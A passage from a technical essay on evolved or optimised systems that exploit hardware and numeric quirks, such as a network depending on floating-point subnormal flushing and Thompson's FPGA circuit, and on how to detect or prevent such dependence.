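The 2017 network would probably be less robust to a change in conditions than Thompson's circuit. The circuit's behavior drifted gradually as the chip warmed or cooled, but a machine either flushes subnormals or keeps them, and a switch affects every layer at once. The program would still return ten scores for each image, with no error message. ES also produces a single set of weights, so there is no population that might contain a better-suited alternative.

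Training with noise does not make the network robust to different subnormal settings either. Qiu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that ES finds solutions that tolerate small changes to their weights. But in Foerster's run all the noisy copies presumably used the same subnormal settings, so their average score contained no information about performance under other settings.

Thompson proposed varying the conditions during the search to deal with the problem. Each candidate circuit would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and its score would depend on all of them. A floating-point version would run each noisy copy twice, once with flushing on and once with it off, and use the lower score. Weights that worked only with flushing would then gain nothing from it. This doubles the number of forward passes, and on a GPU it requires two builds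 of the software.

It is easier to check for dependence after training. Rerunning a finished float32 network in float64 removes flushing and most of the rounding, so a large drop in accuracy means the network depends on the number format. For a simulator like Sims's, the equivalent check is to halve the time step and see whether the creature still swims as fast. Lehman and colleagues recommend regularly watching what evolved solutions do, which would catch a creature that swims in a physically impossible way but not a linear network that classifies digits more accurately than a linear function could.

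A designer who wants the quirk has to preserve it. The program can check the subnormal settings at start-up and stop if they are wrong. Writing the threshold as an explicit activation function is safer, since the network can then work at ordinary scale on almost any machine. However, the design is then no longer a linear network.
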